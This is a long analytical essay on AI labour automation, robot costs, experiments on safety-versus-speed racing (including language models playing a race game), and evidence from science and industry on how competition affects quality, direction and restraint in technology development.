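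These figures show no steady movement towards automation in chat, but chat has become less representative of the business. *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, in The Decoder, reports that coding was shifting from the chat service to the API, which lets other companies' software call Claude directly. In the September 2025 report, 77% of business use through the API was automation. The share is high partly because a program sends the request and there may be no person present to discuss the answer. If the most automated work keeps moving to the API, chat could look more collaborative every year while customers delegate more overall.

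People delegate more to Claude in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, than in ordinary chat. The median chat conversation for writing a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code scores 0.37 points higher than chat on average, and about two thirds of that difference comes from people delegating more within the same kinds of task.

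None of this shows whether anyone lost a job. A programmer who delegates ten tasks may be doing the work of several people who were never hired, or work that nobody would have paid for before. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often required a company to reorganise people's roles.

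Anthropic's staff are an extreme case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. The same employees produced more as they adopted new tools, but a smaller share of the company's hiring went to junior technical posts. An engineer who already works there would see this as augmentation, though a graduate who would have got one of the junior posts might reasonably call it automation. Human attention now limits how much the agents can usefully do, because even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

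### Why software came first

Computer and mathematical jobs make up about 4% of American employment but roughly 30% of Claude's use. High pay is one reason. In Anthropic's data, a typical conversation about the work of the best-paid third of occupations contains about twice as much text, including Claude's internal reasoning, as one about the worst-paid third. Customers are evidently willing to use more computing for better-paid work. Users also write more in these conversations, so Claude's extra output comes with extra human effort, which looks more like helping workers than replacing them.

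But pay can't be the whole explanation. SD Times notes that doctors such as obstetricians, who earn more than programmers, use AI very little. Software is also attractive to automate because programmers have published enormous amounts of code that AI developers can train models on. A computer can check much of the result within seconds by running the program against tests, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts without a person marking them. A legal strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then a lawyer can't be sure that the strategy caused the outcome.

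Once a developer has trained a model that writes good code, it can also serve each additional customer for only the cost of computing. AI developers employ many programmers, so they are the first to use their own coding tools, which speed up work on the next model. A company that cared only about winning the AI race would therefore have good reason to start with software, even if programmers were badly paid.

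Even in computer and mathematical jobs, AI is used for far less than it could do. NDTV's *Worried About AI Taking Your Job?* summarises an Anthropic study from March 2026 in which AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks in these jobs, while actual use covered about 33%. The researchers attribute the gap to legal restrictions, technical limits and the need for human supervision.

### Robots and physical work

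Physical work has almost none of these advantages. Every additional robot needs its own motors, joints and sensors. A robot that practises by trial and error can break things, and nobody has a stock of recorded hand movements comparable to the text on the internet.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which account for 34% of all working hours. They are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that robots can do about half of all physical tasks only in places built around the machine, such as assembly lines. A robot that does a hand packer's job costs $45,400 a year, against $49,000 for the person, so the employer saves about 7%. For welders, cleaners and dishwashers, the robot costs between 3.8 and almost 6 times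 as much as the worker.

Directed technical change helps to explain the difference. Workers in the jobs most exposed to robots earn $22.88 an hour, compared with $52.97 in unexposed jobs. Developers of language models mostly compete with well-paid workers, so they can charge more for each hour of work saved. Robot makers have to undercut the wages of low-paid workers such as dishwashers, even though their machines are expensive.

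Robotics is a large industry. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, but most of them repeat a narrow set of movements and could not take over a whole job. Investors are also funding more general robots. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, announced in September 2025 that it had raised more than $1 billion. By comparison, Anthropic spent that much on computing about every three weeks in the first half of 2026.

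The forecast for physical work depends heavily on robot prices. Anthropic's researchers expect that if these prices follow past trends, robots will take 40 years to become competitive in 10% of job tasks. The past trend is a fall of about 3% a year, or roughly 70% over 40 years. Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of an article in *The Economist* reports that one Chinese company's average price for a humanoid robot fell by 72% in two years. This may partly reflect a switch to smaller or simpler models, and buyers must also pay for installation and repairs. Still, if other makers could match that fall for robots that do useful work, the 40-year estimate would be far too long.

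### Causes that the data leave open

It is hard to tell from investment figures how much money goes to replacing workers rather than assisting them, because the main investment is in general-purpose models. The same model can draft a contract alone or comment on a lawyer's draft, so the money spent on training it can't be assigned to either use. The use is settled only later, when developers design products around the model and customers decide how to use them.

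Usage data are more direct evidence of that decision, but several causes could produce the same pattern. Customers may automate a task because the worker is expensive, because AI does it well, or because the product makes delegation easy. Anthropic's comparison offers some evidence that the product matters, since Claude Code sessions are more autonomous than chats even when both use the same class of model. But people also choose Claude Code because they want to delegate. The data cover only one company's customers, and Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that Anthropic has an interest in presenting its technology as revolutionary.

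Effects on jobs are difficult to trace even decades later. Anthropic's robot study found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs more exposed to robots. Another Anthropic review notes that studies of industrial robots have reached opposing conclusions about employment. One difficulty is that exposed jobs were often in factories, which also faced competition from imports.

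A change in payroll tax would provide a better test. If one country raised the tax and its employers then automated more than employers elsewhere who could buy the same models, labour costs would be a likely cause. But the result would mainly show how customers choose among existing products. Frontier developers sell to the whole world, so a tax change in one country would hardly affect what they decide to invent, unless the country were very large.

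## Laboratory experiments on racing and risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han asked pairs of people to run imaginary companies competing for "technological supremacy".

### The rules of the game

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. In each round, both players in a pair chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Each choice also earned points straight away. The first number in each cell of the table is player A's points and the second is player B's.

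| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A chooses Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each. Players could see each other's previous choice, points, risk and progress.

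Players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their points from the race, while losers kept theirs regardless of how often they had chosen Unsafe. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, if players A and B always choose Safe, each gets 9 points from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. If A instead chooses Unsafe once, A finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. A then has 8 + 2.4 + 100 = 110.4 points, but the risk of a setback is 60% × 1/9, or 6.7%, so A's expected score is about 103. B gets 8.6 points. The next table applies the paper's payoff formula to this case and three others.

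| A's expected points over nine rounds | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| A chooses Unsafe once, B never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| A always chooses Unsafe, B never does | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A single Unsafe move has a high payoff at every level of risk, as long as the rival doesn't respond. If both players always choose Unsafe, they do much worse than if both stay safe, except when the maximum risk is 10%, where they do slightly better.

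### Failed predictions and later findings

Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, to affect how often that player chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, even though choosing it every round paid, on average, only a quarter as much at the higher risk. Players' choices of gamble barely predicted how often they chose Unsafe.

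After seeing how people played, the researchers added the group with a 10% maximum risk. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than the other groups. But the researchers tested the risk levels on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and only 23% of the 60% group. When they controlled for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

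The clearest pattern in further analysis of the data was that players copied each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Players who started with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads people to take risks, is much weaker. In one version of the analysis, players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had just chosen Safe. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it rose to 0.11 when the researchers left out each player's first move. In a simpler version, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often instead. It would not be safe to base a policy on this result until someone has repeated it with a prediction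 registered in advance.

Even the copying may not show that a rival's choice causes a player to make the same one, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far. Pairing players with a computer-controlled rival that chose at random would test this more cleanly.

Domingos and Han also built a model in which players tend to adopt whichever strategy scores more points. When players do this reliably, the model predicts mostly Unsafe choices at the two lower risks and almost none at 90%. To match what people did, the researchers had to make imitation so unreliable that a player would switch to a strategy worth 50 points more only 62% of the time. The fit is therefore better evidence of how noisy people's choices were than of the strategies they followed.

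The experiment also can't isolate the effect of competition, because every player had a rival and the same prize to win. An Unsafe choice earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one in every round, whatever the rival did, so people might have chosen it often even without a race. The researchers suggest that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, but their data don't test that advice because, as they acknowledge, they held competition constant.

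### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
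|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was lowest and almost never when it was highest. Over the first five rounds, it chose Unsafe 33% of the time on average, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 56% for people.

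People varied much more than any one model did. The researchers sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe ones. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but it still behaved differently. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people would do next, but a poor predictor of the model's next choice.

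With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of group size, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoffs also changed with group size. When everyone chose Safe, each player earned 1 point per round in a two-player race but lost 0.2 points per round in a five-player race.

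It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Changing the prompt from describing a very cautious executive to a very risk-seeking one also raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points among the models they tested this way. A language model's choices in this game are therefore poor evidence of what a company's managers would do.

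### Patent races and tournaments

Older experiments test whether rivalry makes people invest more in research, which is relevant to the pace of development. In these games, players usually pay for a better chance of moving forward, and nobody faces a safety risk.

Zizzo (2001), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tested the theory of Harris and Vickers, in which the leader invests more than the follower. The leaders in his experiment did not invest more than followers fairly close behind, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, but so did players in general. He concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

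A later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, produced results closer to the theory. Tied players made the most effort on average, followed by leaders and then followers. Both experiments are consistent with a close race encouraging effort, but their results differ on whether a small lead discourages the player behind.

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, varied the strength of competition. A leader earned a monopoly profit and a follower earned nothing. Tied players shared the whole monopoly profit in one group, shared half of it in another, and earned nothing in the group with full competition.

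If the monopoly profit is 100, tied players earn 50 each without competition and nothing under full competition. A tied player who moves ahead therefore gains 50 without competition and 100 under full competition. A follower who catches up gains 50 without competition and nothing under full competition, at least until the follower can take the lead. As expected from these payoffs, stronger competition made tied players invest more and followers invest less, and followers cut back most when the game was likely to end soon. Overall, competition increased innovation.

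This experiment is better evidence about how competition affects speed than the AI race experiment, because the researchers changed only the amount of competition. It suggests that price cuts among developers with similar models could speed up research, since a developer would gain more by pulling ahead. But the same pressure could lead a developer that is far behind to spend less.

Tournament experiments study risk-taking instead of effort. According to the review by Domingos and Han, people often take more risks when a gamble can improve their rank, when they are unlikely to win otherwise, or when the winner takes most of the reward. If second place earns nothing, a player who would otherwise finish second has nothing to lose by gambling. The size of the effect depends on the rules, the player's position and earlier results.

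Followers may spend less and take more risks at the same time. In a patent race, a follower saves money by giving up. In the AI race game, an Unsafe move costs nothing up front, and a player who chooses it but still loses the race never faces the setback. A real developer that has fallen behind can spend less, take more risks, or do both, and cutting safety tests may be cheaper than buying more chips.

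### Competition and moral behaviour

The largest experiment on how competition affects conduct is *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), which is not about technology. The researchers had 45 teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to one of the designs, and within it to a group with or without competition.

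In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned 10p for each. Those in the competition group could earn another 70p by reporting more than someone else, which gave them an extra reason to lie. In another, people in groups of 25 competed for £10 and then decided how much of a separate 50p to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.15), less than half the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a person picked at random from the group without competition would behave better than one from the competition group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. Four designs had unusual differences in dropout between the groups, and allowing for this reduced the estimate to about 0.065.

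The results varied widely between designs. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single randomly chosen design could plausibly produce anything from a harmful effect of 0.48 standard deviations to a beneficial one of 0.31. The designs in which bad behaviour helped people win did not give clearly different results from the rest, although the study had limited power to detect a difference. One experiment on AI races, with one set of rules, therefore can't establish how people generally behave in them.

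A small average effect could still matter. If a catastrophe depends only on the least careful developer, as in Polborn's model, the important effect is the one competition has on the most reckless participant, and an average can hide it.

### From a £2 prize to a company

The prize in the AI race experiment was worth £2, and a player's total bonus could not exceed £5. People may take a gamble with £2 that they would refuse with their savings. But a larger prize might also tempt them to take risks they would otherwise avoid. The experiment did not vary the stakes, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

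The participants in the study by Huber and colleagues were 28 years old on average, and 39% were students. They competed against strangers, decided alone and had at most two minutes for each choice. A company's managers have months to decide and can ask lawyers and safety researchers for advice. They also answer to investors who may want them to move faster. These differences could make companies either more or less careful than the participants.

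The biggest difference is that an Unsafe choice in the AI race game endangers only the player who makes it, so the game leaves out the hazard externality. Being in second place can even protect a player from the setback, whereas a catastrophe caused by the leading AI developer would also harm the company behind it. With a 90% maximum risk, a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe can expect about 7 points by doing the same. A player who instead chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on stays half a step behind, never faces the setback and keeps 16.6 points.

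The models of shared catastrophe give conflicting predictions about whether players would hold back if a setback wiped out both players' points, and the experiment cannot show which is right. The designs collected by Huber and colleagues do include harm to other people, but the harm is that a charity or a stranger receives a few pence less.

A better experiment would randomly assign players to face a rival or play alone for the same rewards. It would also vary whether a setback affected only the player who caused it, both players, or a third person who had no say in the race. Comparing these groups would show how much of the risk-taking comes from rivalry and how much from setbacks falling on others.

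## What racing did in science and other industries

Structural biologists compete to be the first to work out and publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. Economists can use these scores to check whether rivals who hurried did worse work, which is very hard to do in most fields.

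### Rushed proteins

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 structures, each the first deposited for its protein. To estimate how important each protein had looked before the work began, they predicted how many citations its structure would attract in its first three years, using only facts available beforehand, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They call this prediction the project's potential. It is a rough measure, explaining about 18% of the variation in how structures ranked by citations.

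Among university and company scientists, projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely than those at the 10th to end in a race between two teams. The scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years, but the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, an average low-potential structure was better than roughly three quarters of the high-potential ones.

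Allowing for the size of the molecule, in case important proteins are harder to solve, reduced the quality gap by only a tenth, and individual laboratories did worse work on their important projects than on their others. The best check is a comparison with structural-genomics groups, which governments fund to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less reason to care about being first. They spent almost two months longer on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, and their high-potential structures were about 0.3 standard deviations lower in quality, compared with 0.7 for other scientists.

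Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the groups to competition, which they estimate cut more than four months from the work and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The estimate assumes that hidden difficulty rises with importance equally in both groups, which could be wrong because the genomics groups chose smaller and simpler proteins on average. But those groups also cared a little about being first, which would make the estimate too low.

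A survey experiment avoids this problem by assigning the competition at random. Structural biologists asked to imagine that a rival was almost certainly working on the same project said they would finish in 11 months, while those asked to imagine having no rival said 17. The first group also scored 3.4% lower on the checks they planned to do. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed answered similarly. However, fewer than one in ten people contacted replied, and those who did may not have wanted to admit they would cut corners.

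Other scientists later solved many of the same proteins again, which closed about three quarters of the quality gap, but the best version appeared on average four years after the first. Each new attempt usually started almost from scratch and cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The lower part of that range is more believable, because the top figure counts every repeated structure, including many that did not improve on the original.

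### How much second place loses

How hard people race should depend on what the loser gets. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races in which both teams had deposited the same structure before either result became public. The losing team had therefore finished its work, and experience and university prestige did little to predict the winner, so comparing the two teams shows roughly what being first was worth.

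Coming second still earned substantial credit. The losing paper received 44% of the pair's total citations, 21% fewer than the winning paper, and was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The later work of scientists on the losing team also attracted 20% fewer citations, or 34% fewer for novices.

In a survey of 822 structural biologists, respondents thought the loser of a race would get 59% fewer citations, which was much worse than the actual loss. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%.

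The difference matters in Gan's model of AI development, where the pressure to race depends on π, the share of the stakes that only the winner receives. In these races, π was about 12% when measured in citations, but the scientists' answers imply 42%, close to the 50% in Gan's baseline. AI developers who made the same mistake would race harder than their real payoffs justify. Evidence that second place is profitable would then do little to restrain them unless they believed it. Scientists can learn from thousands of past races, but AI developers have no finished race to general-purpose AI labour to learn from.

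### Quick drugs and slow vaccines

Competition can also change what people work on. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) compared the Covid-19 projects that companies started before and after 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Vaccines fell from 46% of new projects to 19%. Companies kept starting vaccine projects at about the same rate but started many more drug projects, often to test existing medicines for a new use. Part of the change came from newcomers with little experience of vaccines. But even among companies that had worked on both vaccines and drugs for infectious diseases, the share choosing a vaccine fell from 76% to 51%.

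Bryan and colleagues explain the shift with an example in which a vaccine is worth 10, a drug is worth 6, and whichever comes second loses half its value. Developing the vaccine first yields 13 in total, and developing the drug first yields 11. Suppose each company has a 1% chance per month of completing a vaccine or a 2% chance of completing a drug, and discounts future rewards by 10% a year. By their formula, a single company would start with the vaccine, and if two companies both did, neither would gain by switching. If three did, each would gain by switching to the drug, even though developing the vaccine first is still better for society. With two rivals, a company is more likely to lose the vaccine race, and the drug gives it a better chance of winning something soon.

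The study estimates that a planner acting for society would have put 74% more firms on vaccines. Most of that gap comes not from racing but from the fact that a company collects only part of what a vaccine is worth to the public. If companies had collected all of it, only 10.2% of the gap would have remained. The planner's choice also comes from a model and can't be observed. The comparison before and after 11 March doesn't isolate the effect of competition either, because the number of patients was rising when the declaration came, which made treatments more urgent. The study is therefore modest evidence that rivalry distorts the direction of research, and stronger evidence that companies choose research according to how much of its value they can collect.

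Public money seems to have sped up vaccine trials. According to Medical Xpress (2021), research co-authored by the economist Patrick Gaule found that trials in the United States and China were on average two months faster than elsewhere. Both countries had offered early incentives, but they also have large drug industries, which could explain some of the difference.

In AI, the mechanism in the example would favour products that a developer can release within months over more valuable ones that take years. It would not affect whether those quick products replace or assist workers.

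### Inspectors who compete for customers

Most American states that require vehicle emissions tests leave the testing to private firms. A driver wants to pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in the choice of firm. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed a larger share of vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Pass rates could also vary because vehicles differ from place to place, but the lost customers show why a facility would be lenient. The paper also cites theoretical work in which a monopoly produces less corruption than two competing firms.

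The closest parallel in AI is an outside auditor. If developers can choose who audits them, an auditor that delays a release risks losing the client to a more lenient competitor. A regulator could remove this incentive to be lenient by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee charged to all developers.

### Where competition helped

*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, a research summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that competition had the opposite effect on workplace safety. Companies under more competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. These findings are compatible with the emissions study if the important difference is who pays. An employer usually bears part of the cost of a worker's injury, through compensation, lost work and difficulty in hiring. A testing facility that passes a dirty car bears almost none of the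 cost of the pollution.

Inspection can also keep competitors careful. The United States let airlines compete on fares and routes from 1978 but kept federal safety rules, and the accident rate continued to fall. This shows that fiercer competition need not make an industry more dangerous when inspectors can ground its planes, though it does not show that competition made flying safer, since the rate was already falling. Airlines also have their own reasons to avoid crashes, which drive away passengers and destroy expensive aircraft.

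More competition does not always speed up innovation. In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues compared British industries over about two decades, using profit margins to measure competition and patents to measure innovation. To separate cause from effect, they used policy changes such as the European single market, which increased competition in some industries more than others. Innovation was highest at a moderate level of competition. Aghion's later laboratory experiment may explain this, because competition encouraged tied players to innovate but discouraged those who were behind.

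Garfinkel and Hammoudeh argue in *Competition and Innovation Revisited* that such research suffers from adding up innovation across whole firms or industries, and from the influence of each firm's distance from the technological frontier. Even if the curve is right, AI is hard to place on it. OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals, which should encourage both to invest, but price cuts and free models reduce what either can earn from its next advance. For now, investors are covering much of the cost, so low profits have not slowed development as they might in an older industry.

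Cheap copies can push companies towards new products. According to *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2022), drug companies moved new development away from markets that generic drugs already served well. They also shifted towards biologics, which are made from living cells and are harder to copy than ordinary chemical drugs. Open-weight models may have a similar effect on frontier developers.

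### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hill and Stein expect similar rushing in other fields when three conditions hold: researchers agree on which projects are valuable, losing carries a penalty, and more time reliably improves the work. AI developers seem to meet the first, since they all want systems that can write software and do research. They also act as though being late would hurt them badly. The third is less certain because, as in Gan's model, it depends on progress in safety research.

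Buyers of AI can see many errors, but they can rarely tell how thoroughly a developer tested for dangerous behaviour. Making that information public might help less than expected. Anyone can look up the quality scores in the Protein Data Bank, yet scientists still rushed their work, because being first helped their careers more than a better score did. Test results would change developers' behaviour more if a poor result delayed a release or reduced sales.

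A protein's structure has only one first publication, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. Customers who dislike one model can switch to another, so developers can quickly lose business for some kinds of haste, but only when it causes faults that customers notice and care about. Switching can also reward lax standards, as when drivers choose a tester who is lenient on emissions. Developers can fix many faults in the next version, much as biologists solved poor structures again, but they could not repair a catastrophe in the same way.

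Entry costs differ even more. A structure costs about $120,000, so many laboratories can join a race, while a frontier AI developer needs billions of dollars. In the drug example, the pull towards quick projects became decisive only when a third company joined, so having few AI developers may limit that distortion. Having few developers may also make restraint easier to organise.

By informal custom, early structural biologists usually left a protein's structure to the first team to announce that it had grown crystals of the protein, which is often the hardest step. Teams still competed to grow the crystals, but the winner could then take its time. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret.

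This custom resembles OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. Frontier developers, like the early biologists, are few enough to know who their rivals are. But a crystal is much easier to recognise than a project close to AGI, and a biologist who gave way had other proteins to work on.

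## Technologies that were pursued and technologies that were held back

The structural biologists' custom of giving way to one another did not last. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, think no restraint lasts if a technology is valuable enough. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of technology, so people can delay full automation but can't prevent it.

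### The argument that full automation is inevitable

Every invention depends on earlier ones, and Barnett and his co-founders think that once those exist, someone soon takes the next step. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that had no contact with each other also reached similar results. When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigation, currency, street grids and a standing army.

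Governments have often failed to suppress useful techniques. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. Barnett and colleagues don't count nuclear power as a counterexample, because coal, gas and dams generate electricity at a similar cost. They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but think it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They treat nuclear weapons as the real test, since these have no substitute, and many countries built them.

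Some writers expect countries to pursue AI that can work without people, as they pursued weapons, because a country that refused it would fall behind. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, but robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. These writers therefore see AI that assists workers as a passing stage.

Lists of famous simultaneous inventions can't show how common independent invention is, because they leave out everything that only one person invented. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure it properly. In several scientific fields, about 2% to 3% of discoveries had more than one independent discoverer. If someone else has a 2% to 3% chance of making a given discovery each year, then more likely than not, nobody else will make it within 20 years. At 10% a year, which Clancy thinks plausible for recognizably important ideas,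 the chance that nobody else makes it in that time falls to 12%.

Everyone in the AI industry can see that general-purpose AI labour would be valuable, so Clancy's evidence supports the view that others would carry on if one developer stopped. It gives much less support to the claim that people will develop the same technologies "in roughly the same way" whatever they choose. After the First World War cut contact between scientists on the two sides, the subjects they published on drifted further apart each year until the war ended.

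### Whether, when and in what form

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago accepts that technologies depend on earlier ones, but denies that this determines when they arrive, what form they take or who controls them. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never built carts. Governments subsidised wind and solar power for years before either could compete with coal, and prices fell as production grew. Google chose to publish the design behind today's language models, and donors who expected no return paid for OpenAI's early work. Drago thinks these choices brought advanced AI decades closer.

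The wheel is a weak precedent for a competitive industry. The Aztecs could manage without carts partly because their neighbours had none either, whereas an AI developer can try a rival's new model on the day of its release. Renewable energy is a better example, because public money helped a less harmful technology win customers from an established one. But that took decades, and renewables eventually had to match the older technology on price. Drago hopes that models controlled by individual users, together with very capable systems for narrow tasks, can likewise win customers from full automation, but he admits he can't guarantee it.

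Drago also calls the inevitability argument unfalsifiable. If a technology arrives late, the argument's defenders can say its advantage was too small, and if it never arrives, they can say it is too soon to tell, as Barnett and colleagues do about cloning. Barnett and colleagues could make their claim testable by stating beforehand how large an advantage a technology needs and how soon it should then appear.

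The two sides disagree less about whether automation will arrive than their language suggests. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay and regulation may be possible, and Drago mostly defends steering the order in which technologies appear. *Are technologies inevitable* takes a position between them, arguing that policy can probably greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to appear eventually.

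Both sides have a commercial interest in their position. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is working on AI that individual users control. Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help to make it so. In the stag hunt, a developer that is certain its rivals will race is better off racing too. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes two historians who make the general point that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief "has real consequences", even if they are wrong.

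### Biologists who paused

In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. Researchers largely complied. Seven months later, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health made these rules conditions for funding in 1976, then relaxed them within a few years as the danger began to seem smaller than Berg's group had feared.

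The moratorium was pacing in the sense used for AI, and it worked. But the biologists were few and depended on the same public funds, and hardly anyone was selling products made with the technique. Unlike the AI developers that paused in 2026, they had no customers or shareholders waiting. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the method, started only in 1976, and human insulin made by altered bacteria reached American patients in the 1980s. The moratorium slightly delayed the technology and changed how it was introduced.

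Restraint on cloning people has lasted much longer. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many countries have since banned the cloning of people, and there has been no confirmed case. Companies sell cloned pets and horses, so the technique has some commercial value where the law allows it. Cloning a person would earn a company little by comparison, and most attempts at cloning animals fail before birth.

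The rule against editing the genes of embryos that will become children has already been broken once. In 2018, a news report and the Chinese scientist He Jiankui himself revealed the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. A clinic that kept quiet might have escaped notice, because an edited child looks like any other. Demand for editing has also been limited, since parents who want to avoid an inherited disease can usually have their embryos screened instead.

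### Nuclear power and other resisted temptations

The research group AI Impacts runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. By 2023, AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger had studied nuclear power, geoengineering and the deliberate infection of volunteers to test vaccines.

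AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that resistance to nuclear power cost $1 billion to $10 billion and led to 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety oversight made American reactors ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had cut the cost by a steady proportion. Opposition then slowed construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn, and reactors stayed expensive. Restrictions on using a technology can therefore last partly because they keep it from improving.

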